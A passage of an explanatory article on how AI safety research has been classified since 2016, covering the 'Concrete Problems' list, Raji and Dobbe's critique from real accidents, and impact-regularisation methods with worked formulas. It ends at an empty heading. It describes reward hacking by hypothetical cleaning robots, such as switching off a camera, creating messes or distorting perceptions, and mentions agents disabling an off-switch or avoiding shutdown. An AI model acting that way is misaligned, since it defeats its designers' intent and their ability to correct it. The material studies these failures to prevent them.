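# Classifying AI safety research by what it does: the main schemes since 2016 and what became of their categories

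## What does it mean to sort safety research by what it does?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems come to cause harm and how to prevent it. The field runs from mathematics about idealised learners to the testing of commercial chatbots, and several groups of researchers have tried to divide it into parts. Some divide it by the harm they fear, such as a cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI. Others divide it by what researchers build, measure or change.

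Three widely known schemes start mainly from the work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents and groups them by the point at which the making of a system goes wrong. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by dividing the work into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbance) and assurance (checking and controlling it). Vika (2018) announced the blog on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021; ML stands for machine learning) proposes robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which mean roughly withstanding hazards, spotting them, steering the system itself, and reducing dangers in its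 surroundings.

### Models, objectives and agents

At the core of a modern AI system sits a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers do not set the weights by hand. They choose a quantity that scores the model's output, and a training procedure alters the weights, over and over, so as to improve the score. That quantity is the objective function. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge set out the textbook case, in which the model predicts a label for each example and a loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction lies from the true label, with lower values better. Training then means choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples,

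$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i;\theta)),$$

where $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the model's prediction for example $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the true label. The usual method, gradient descent, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

Two features of this procedure matter for safety. First, the designer chooses the loss function, and nothing in the mathematics ensures that it measures what the designer cares about. Second, in the Cambridge notes, the finished model is evaluated on holdout data, which are examples not used in training. A low loss on holdout data is good evidence that the model will do well on similar data, but much weaker evidence about how it will do on different kinds of data.

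In reinforcement learning, the objective function is a running total of rewards. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, chooses an action according to its policy (the rule that links situations to actions), carries it out, and receives a reward and a new state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over the long run, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their running example. The office is the environment, the robot's movements are the actions, and the reward might be a number that rises as the mess disappears. A person can ignore a program's bad recommendation, but a robot acts on its own errors. Amodei and colleagues counted growing autonomy of this kind among the trends that made research on accidents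 more pressing.

A language model learns from large quantities of text, typically by predicting how a passage continues. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this stage pre-training in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. They distinguish it from post-training, in which developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward may come from human ratings of the model's answers or from automatic checks on work such as mathematics and code.

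A language-model agent is a language model plus scaffolding, the software that gives it tools such as a browser or a memory and returns the results to it, so that it can plan its next step with little human help. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this changed training, from early reinforcement learning that aimed at single good answers to newer work that treats the model as the policy in a long chain of decisions. The terms used for the cleaning robot carry over fairly well. The state is the text and tool results so far, and the action is the next message or command. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a language model can also stand in for the environment and its reward function, in which case one fallible model grades another.

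### Hazards, threat models and interventions

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) brought the vocabulary of industrial safety engineering to AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential.) A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a tank of toxic gas or a model that can write working malware. A threat model describes how harm could come about, including who or what causes it and the steps involved. For example, a criminal group could gain access to the model and use it to write a program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software, locking staff out of patient records. An intervention is a measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a training method, a test or a monitor.

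Usage varies a little. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "threat" on its own only for a hazard with intent behind it, which would exclude a corroded valve. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines threat modelling more broadly, to include exploitation, misuse and any other way a system could cause harm, so accidents have threat models too.

To show how interventions relate to a hazard, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a notional equation:

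Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is, "exposure" the extent to which people and property meet it, and "vulnerability" how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the equation is an aid to thought rather than a formula for calculating risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant that might leak. The owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from populated areas, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The first measure is work for a chemist, the second for a planner and the third for a maker of safety equipment, and progress on one does little to advance the others. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version that divides the product by the ability to cope, since a town with an evacuation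 plan and a good hospital loses less to the same leak.

One intervention can also guard against several dangers. Protective clothing guards against many chemicals, and a remote site spares the neighbours a fire or an explosion as well as a leak. A similar case in AI is the anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs or behaviour unlike those it has processed before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anomaly detection can help catch a system that earns a high score in a way that defeats its designer's intent, reveal suspicious activity on a network, and trigger a fail-safe when something unforeseen happens. A researcher can improve the detector without first settling which of these dangers is the most likely. A catalogue arranged by danger would have to list the detector three times, just as one arranged by intervention would have to list the chemical leak more than once.

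### Four ways to sort

Interventions and dangers are only two of the possible starting points. The same plant can be catalogued in four quite different ways, depending on the question the cataloguer asks.

| Sorted by | Question | Entries for a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | What harm, and who or what brings it about? | Leak, fire, sabotage |
| Cause of failure | What went wrong? | Corroded valve, error in the manual, untrained operator |
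| Intervention | What does the work do about it? | Milder chemicals, distant site, protective clothing |
| Stage | When does the work take place? | Design, construction, operation, clean-up |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges its chapter on risks by threat: malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including unreliable output and loss of control) and systemic risks to the labour market and human autonomy. An official who worries about biological weapons can find the evidence in one place. But techniques such as content filters and adversarial training (training a model on inputs that developers built to make it fail) don't belong to any single threat, so the report discusses technical safeguards in their own section and again in passages on mitigation under the individual risks.

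Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by cause of failure, "according to where in the process things went wrong". A designer may have written down the wrong objective, may have a sound objective that is impractical to check often, or may have a sound objective and a faulty learning process. This order is natural for engineers because knowing the cause helps them find a repair, but it depends on each failure having a single cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that modern systems are full of feedback loops and multiple causes, so looking for one root cause tends to miss much of what contributed to an accident. For example, an AI agent that deletes the wrong files may have had a poor objective, too little supervision and an unfamiliar computer to work on.

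Sorting by intervention doesn't require a diagnosis, and the 2021 scheme comes closest to a pure case, since three of its four areas amount to verbs. But anyone sorting this way still has to choose which interventions to distinguish. After presenting the four areas of 2021, Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that much safety research would also fit under AI security, transparency and machine ethics.

The fourth approach sorts safety research by stage in a system's life, from conception to use. Developers collect data, pre-train a model, refine it, combine it with other software, release it and monitor what happens, and safety work can apply to any of these steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), opens with risk assessment and then turns to development, which it divides into specification and validation, design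 and implementation, and verification.

The four approaches overlap, so each of these schemes sorts research only mainly by what it does. "Specification" is a step in a sequence in the Singapore document, while for Ortega and Maini it is a whole area of research. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, defined assurance as work on understanding and controlling a system "before and during its operation", which added timing to a scheme that is mostly about kinds of work. The 2016 list sorts by cause but takes several of its titles from the remedy ("avoiding reward hacking", "safe exploration"). Systemic safety differs from the other three categories in the 2021 scheme because it is defined by where the danger lies, in the institutions and software around an AI system.

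### Tests of a scheme

Whether a scheme sorts well is partly an empirical matter, and four questions help to answer it. The simplest is whether each piece of work falls in one category. A piece of work can do so and still help against several dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues call their four problems "interconnected and interdependent" and picture them as layers of protection, each covering holes in the others. This overlap in benefits is harmless and even intended. But if two careful readers would file the same paper under different headings, nobody can say with confidence how much work a category receives or whether it has too few people.

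A scheme's omissions should be judged against what its designers set out to cover. Amodei and colleagues limited their list to accidents and expressly set aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, so they left out deliberate misuse by choice. Hendrycks and colleagues covered more, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes in comparing the two, but still called their list non-exhaustive. Ortega and Maini went a little further in the passage that *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* quotes, where they felt that their three areas covered "a sufficiently wide spectrum" to be useful for ongoing and future research. A gap is a stronger objection to a claim like that than to a list presented as partial.

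A scheme may also be tidy and complete without anyone working in the way it describes. There is some evidence that the DeepMind categories have been adopted. The organisers of the ICLR workshop arranged its topics under them, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three headings in a brief on AI safety. These uses show that the scheme is handy for explaining the field, but teams, benchmarks and funding calls that keep to its boundaries would be better evidence that researchers divide their work by it.

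The remaining question is whether the categories survive changes in technology. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 with reinforcement-learning agents and simple predictors in mind, and expected similar issues to arise in other kinds of system. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues kept some of those themes and added problems that came with very large pre-trained models, such as unplanned abilities that users sometimes discovered only after release. Language-model agents have since brought the two kinds of system together, with a pre-trained model as the agent's policy. A category can fall out of use because its problem goes away or because researchers start filing the problem under another name.

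## What was on the 2016 list of concrete problems, and how was it sorted?

A broader agenda already existed when Amodei and colleagues drew up their list of five problems. In 2015 a conference on the future of AI produced a draft list of research topics, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes these topics, which covered unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy as well as computer science.

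The computer-science part has four headings, each tied to a way a system can fail. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that a system that meets those requirements does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means making sure people can correct it once it is running.

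Russell and colleagues explained the difference between verification and validity with a formula. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A system with such a proof can still do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world or $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Both kinds of failure reappear on the 2016 list, where the vacuum cleaner would count as reward hacking and a false assumption about the environment as distributional shift.

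The rest of the article covered systems that might eventually surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that any non-negligible chance of this justified a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They listed long-term topics such as systems that tamper with their own reward signals and systems that act to avoid being shut down, but proposed hardly any specific experiments.

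### Why accidents, and why in ordinary machine learning

Amodei and colleagues narrowed this agenda to accidents in the kinds of systems that researchers were already building. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They noted that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly chosen objective. They thought that relying on such cases was unnecessary for productive discussion and led to imprecise speculation.

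In the interview *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained his reasons to Baum, the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He had worked on speech recognition and had seen systems that were nearly as good as people on clear recordings fail badly on accents and background noise. The research on such failures was scattered, and much of it was old. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about AI smarter than humans, and found them thought-provoking. He did not deny that extreme scenarios might arise, and he thought many of them were the same five problems in a much more powerful system. He disagreed about tactics and wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher guesses at a problem, tests a real system for it, and revises the guess.

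The problems were called "concrete" because they were ready for experiment, not because they were already doing damage. Olah (2016) announced the work on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with very advanced AI, presented an agenda that also used machine learning but started from future systems. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* is organised around six potential problems with highly capable systems.

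The choice of ordinary systems also made the paper easier to accept. Amodei told Baum that the response had been positive both among people worried about long-term risk and among sceptics such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had doubted that anyone could do useful work on such a vague subject. Years later, in a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah helped to start, one founder recalled the paper as "almost a kind of political project" and said he had talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for it. He thought the paper had succeeded at building consensus but that its problems had not held up so well. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the list partly reflects what a wide group of researchers could agree on in 2016.

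### Five mistakes of a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by cause, and the office-cleaning robot can run into all of them. Side effects and reward hacking come from wrong objectives. Amodei and colleagues counted an objective as wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Scalable oversight deals with objectives that take too many resources to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift involve trouble in learning, which covers poor data, a model too simple for the task, and actions taken before the system has learned enough.

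Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot loses nothing by knocking it over and may save time. The broken vase is a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but a building contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues thought a general solution was possible because a broken vase is bad whatever the robot's task, so what a cleaning robot learns about avoiding damage might also help a painting robot. For a first experiment, they suggested a simple simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past several vases. The goal would stay the same while the obstacles changed at random between attempts, and the agent would have to learn to avoid them without being told to.

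In reward hacking, the objective concerns the right task but has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. Amodei and colleagues also imagined a designer who notices that thorough cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for the amount it uses. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. The proposed experiments start from the "delusion box", a simulated device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to earn high reward. Amodei and colleagues wanted more realistic versions, such as a physics simulation where the agent can alter the light around it, so that researchers could look for learning methods that keep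 the agent working on the outside world instead of its perceptions.

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour out of a small amount of careful checking. The cleaning robot's owner may want an office that would still look good after several hours of inspection. Nobody can inspect the result of every training attempt for that long, so the designer relies on cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put lost phones aside, but as Amodei told Baum, nobody would sell a robot that asked about every object. In the first proposed experiment, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart while seeing its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts, and the researcher checks whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it always saw the reward. The next experiment would use Atari games, with the agent choosing the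 few moments when it asks for its score. Tasks such as robot walking, with rewards supplied directly by people, might follow.

A learning agent also has to try actions that do not look best, to find out what they do. The office robot can benefit from experimenting with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often prevent such accidents with hand-written rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. These rules are enough when only a few things can go wrong and the engineer knows them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues proposed a set of simulated environments full of different dangers, both physical and abstract. The dangers would follow enough of a pattern for a good agent to foresee them, but vary enough that it could not just memorise them.

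The last problem arises when the robot moves to a new place. Strategies it learned on a factory floor, such as using harsh chemicals, could do damage in an office, and if it has never seen a pet it may try to wash one with soap. In the 2016 paper's notation, the training data come from a distribution $p_0$ and the data encountered in use come from a different distribution $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should recognise when it is performing badly so it can act cautiously or ask for help.

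One existing method shows why this is hard. Assume that the right answer $y$ to any given input $x$ is the same in both settings, so that

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x),$$

and only the mix of inputs changes. The designer can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, which gives more influence to inputs that are rare in training and common in use, and estimate how well the model will do in its new surroundings. But if the two settings differ a great deal, a handful of examples receive enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that the assumption is untestable, since the designer has few or no correct answers from the new setting, so the method could fail without anyone noticing. The experiment that they suggested sets a more modest goal. A speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset should report its confidence accurately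 on noisy and accented speech, even where its transcripts are poor.

### A list of failures with hopeful titles

The problem titles that point to a remedy mostly describe a goal ("avoiding reward hacking") or a property of the system ("safe exploration"). Only "scalable oversight" comes close to naming a kind of work. The techniques appear one level down, as suggestions listed under each problem, with five broad approaches to side effects, ten to reward hacking and six to exploration. Some techniques recur. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals by watching how they behave, appears in some form under all three, whereas a list sorted by technique would have included it once.

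The list therefore groups problems by type of failure and puts interventions under each type. Like a classification by intervention, it doesn't account for who gets hurt or how badly. A broken vase and a regional blackout can come under the same heading if the same kind of mistake caused them, so a researcher can study the mistake that broke the vase in the hope of preventing the blackout.

The list sorts failures more clearly in principle than in practice, and two careful readers could easily file the same piece of work differently. Suppose the designer trains the robot on visible dirt, a signal that is easy to check, and the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug. This is reward hacking, but it is also a failure of oversight, because a thorough inspection would have caught it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged such overlaps, writing that relying on easily checked signals makes both side effects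 and reward hacking worse. They also noted that asking a person to approve risky experiments runs into the problem of scarce oversight. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, brought two of the groups closer together by describing both objectives that are hard to evaluate frequently and trouble during learning as extrapolation from limited information, about the objective in the first case and about the world in the second.

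### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They distinguished security, which concerns attacks on a legitimate AI system, from abuse, which concerns the use of AI to attack others. For example, a criminal fooling a face-recognition system is a security problem, while a criminal training a system to break into websites is abuse. Russell and colleagues had given security its own heading in 2015, but the 2016 list left it out.

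Verification also no longer had its own heading. Amodei and colleagues praised the engineers who had formally verified the US federal aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

The list omits institutions more completely. It has nothing on how the organisation that builds or runs a system operates, such as who may stop a dangerous test or what managers do with a warning. Under policy, Amodei and colleagues mentioned only the economic and social consequences of machine learning.

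Some of these exclusions are hard to maintain. Amodei told Baum about a Google photo service that had labelled Black people as gorillas, which he called an example of distributional shift because much of the training data had lacked people with darker skin. Many people would call the same incident a failure of fairness, which the list set aside. An engineer might fix it in much the same way under either name, but someone who saw it as a fairness problem would much more naturally ask why nobody had collected the missing pictures.

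### The critique from real accidents

In the short workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the list against failures outside the laboratory. They matched three of the five problems to a real case each and examined what the 2016 definitions miss. The cases involve driving systems, a film recommender and a medical adviser. All date from before 2020, so none involves a chatbot.

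Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with two fatal crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. They regard both companies as having tested unfinished products on public roads, where failure was to be expected. Drawing on investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board, they focus mainly on the safeguards, which they argue existed in both cases but were not used properly. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether the operators in the cars were paying attention, but "rarely did so", and the operator in Tempe had been looking at her phone. Raji and Dobbe report that the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could override the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it too heavily and did not react.

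The crashes are imperfect examples of the safe exploration problem, which Amodei and colleagues defined as a problem for agents that try uncertain actions in order to learn from them. Neither car was doing that when it crashed. The Tesla's failure to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky looks more like distributional shift. The argument about neglected safeguards holds under either heading.

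Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A lawsuit, Doe v. Netflix, accused the company of exposing its customers' private viewing records through the contest. The harm came from a company decision and involved no action by an AI agent. Raji and Dobbe also discuss harms that occur before a system does anything, such as low pay for people who label disturbing images, the collection of millions of faces without consent, and the energy used in training. They object that the 2016 definition assumes a well-meaning designer who overlooked something, when a company may go ahead with a product knowing that it harms people with less power.

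Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built on IBM's Watson system for $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles, which were easier to get than evidence about real patients. Raji and Dobbe say that its advice was often too general to be useful. They add that in 2018 regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and that doctors revised their lung-cancer guidelines, while so few cases would not change Watson's advice. They say the project closed as a result, which cannot be right because the article they cite for the hospital's break with IBM appeared in 2017. This error doesn't affect the point about substitutes for evidence, which doesn't depend on the drug.

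Raji and Dobbe draw three recommendations from these cases. Researchers should study mistakes in everyday engineering, such as integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in theory. They should derive their safety problems from real cases. They should also ask what everyone affected by a system needs, because the designer's intention is too narrow a standard. Raji and Dobbe call this a socio-technical approach, which treats the machine, its users and the organisation around it as a single system.

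Others have made similar complaints. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) uses the term "framing trap" for the mistake of considering a technical system without the people who determine how it behaves. It credits AI safety with looking beyond the technical system, though sometimes not far enough. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

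The disagreement also shows in who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences were between authors from the same camp. They say safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the social system that produced it. The measure is rough because the labels were based on keywords and about half of the authors with two or more papers counted as mixed.

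### How good is the reply that the limits were deliberate?

The best defence of the 2016 list is that it covered what it was meant to cover, which was technical accidents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, security and policy, and warned that no general method for limiting side effects could replace extensive testing or careful design. Amodei told Baum that research depends on specialisation and that not everyone can work on everything. On this view, the Netflix case is not an objection, because privacy was outside the list from the start. Harm that a company causes knowingly is also not an accident in the paper's sense.

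One could also reply to the demand for real cases that the problems were not yet serious. Olah had called them minor for the time being, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that they would grow as systems became more autonomous. If so, accidents from 2016 and 2018 would be weak evidence of whether the list had picked the right problems. Amodei looked for evidence in experiments on learning systems, and Raji and Dobbe looked for it in accident investigations. Experiments can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone, but accident reports show what people did with the safeguards they had, which a simulation cannot.

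The defence is weaker for the Uber crash, which fits the paper's definition of an accident. A designer had a task in mind, and the system deployed for it produced a harmful and unexpected result. Amodei and colleagues listed "other machine learning-related implementation errors" among the sources of accidents but gave them no heading. They also noted that people often call the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", and they put that phrase in their title, which encouraged readers to treat five research problems as an outline of the whole subject. For the Uber crash, that outline has headings that cover the car's software but none for the managers who seldom checked on its operators.

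## What became of research on side effects and safe exploration?

The 2016 list put side effects under wrong objectives and safe exploration under problems that arise during learning. Engineers had been writing about safe exploration for years. Amodei and colleagues called it "arguably the most studied" of their five problems and referred readers to existing surveys. They had much less earlier work to review on side effects, and they described their own suggestions as preliminary. By 2021 researchers had turned one of those suggestions, penalizing an agent for changing its environment, into precise formulas and tested them, mostly in tiny simulated worlds.

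### A penalty for changing the world

The suggestion was an impact regulariser, an extra term in the objective that lowers the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the world is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty should outweigh the reward gained when a robot breaks a vase to save a few seconds, but not when it breaks eggs for an omelette, because the task requires broken eggs and its reward is large. A flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent the robot from making the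 omelette.

The designer's most obvious choice of baseline is the world as the agent found it, but Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent penalised for every departure from that state will resist all change, including change caused by nature or other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means that the agent takes the sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three distance measures that they tried scored 0, so the safety penalty made the agent's behaviour worse in those cases.

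Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the world with how it would have looked if the agent had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized when it happens. But standing still is hard to define, and it isn't always harmless. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box drops it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the car would have crashed in the comparison world.

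A passive baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of the 2018 test worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The agent scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with several versions of the passive baseline.

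*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) moved the comparison forward in time with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the moment of the rescue, and then has no reason to put it back. A vase that falls from a tall building is still whole one step later, so to catch delayed effects the method uses a model to simulate several steps of inaction, both after the action and after doing nothing.

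This repair can also fail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrated how in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, with an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside with the door open, the broken vase has become the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. Lindner and colleagues concluded that an agent should undo what it did as a means to its task, such as opening a door, but not the results that were the point of the task, such as a rescued vase. The existing baselines allowed both kinds of undoing or neither, and they considered the problem unsolved.

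### Measuring how much the agent has changed

The designer also has to choose the measure $d$. An early option was to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This treats every irreversible act alike, so an agent that has already broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018 to fix this:

$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \max\{0,\ R(b;k) - R(x;k)\}.$$

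The current state is $x$, the baseline state is $b$, and $N$ is the number of possible states of the world. $R(x;k)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $k$. The formula averages any loss in reachability, compared with the baseline, over all possible states. In a test world where a box blocks the way, the agent can push the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. After either push, the agent cannot return to the exact starting state, so the older measure penalises both equally and the agent takes the short path. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

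Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. They imagined a factory robot whose designers will probably get its reward function wrong at first. If the robot merely goes to the wrong place, they can correct the reward. If it has broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore protect its ability to pursue whatever the right goal turns out to be. Nobody can write that goal down yet, so the designer supplies a set of stand-ins, called auxiliary reward functions. The method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

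$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals.

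Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and each route counts as one action. The three auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase, standing at the window and standing at the desk. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Do nothing | Go around | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable value, flowers | 8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Attainable value, window | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
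| Attainable value, desk | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Final reward with $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0 | 0.37 | 0.245 |

With the task reward alone, the robot walks through the vase. With the penalty it goes around, although nobody told it that vases matter. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the final reward would be 0.39 for going around and 0.415 for walking through, so the robot would break the vase. Protecting the vase thus depends on a weight that the designer has to guess and on at least one auxiliary goal that the vase affects.

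Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals could be generated at random. They used 30 by default, and five were enough in a further test. They tried the method in five gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few dozen squares. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The full method, which could plan with a perfect model of the world, passed all five tests. An ordinary learning agent failed three, and relative reachability failed two. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it missed delayed effects. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and wiped out every auxiliary goal.

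Much of the gain came from the stepwise baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it adopted their design choices. The 2018 paper, which Krakovna and colleagues revised to include the rival measure, supports this expectation, since both measures did well with the stepwise baseline in its sushi, vase and box worlds.

The future-tasks method of 2020 gave these formulas a justification. Side effects matter, Krakovna and colleagues argued, because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for keeping possible future tasks feasible:

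$$\text{auxiliary reward in state } x = \beta\, D(x)\,\big(p_1 V_1(x) + p_2 V_2(x) + \dots + p_n V_n(x)\big).$$

There are $n$ possible future tasks, and $p_i$ is the probability of task $i$, with every possible end state equally likely. $V_i$ is higher the faster the agent could complete task $i$ from its current state, and $D$ gives most weight to the moment when the current task ends. This version brought back the sushi problem. The agent took the dish off the belt in every episode because some future tasks involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues then added an imaginary second agent that had done nothing so far, and gave credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it. This removed the interference, and they proved that it always does so in worlds without chance events.

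The approach was already hard to scale up in these experiments. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest test, a version of the puzzle game Sokoban with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

### Beyond the gridworld

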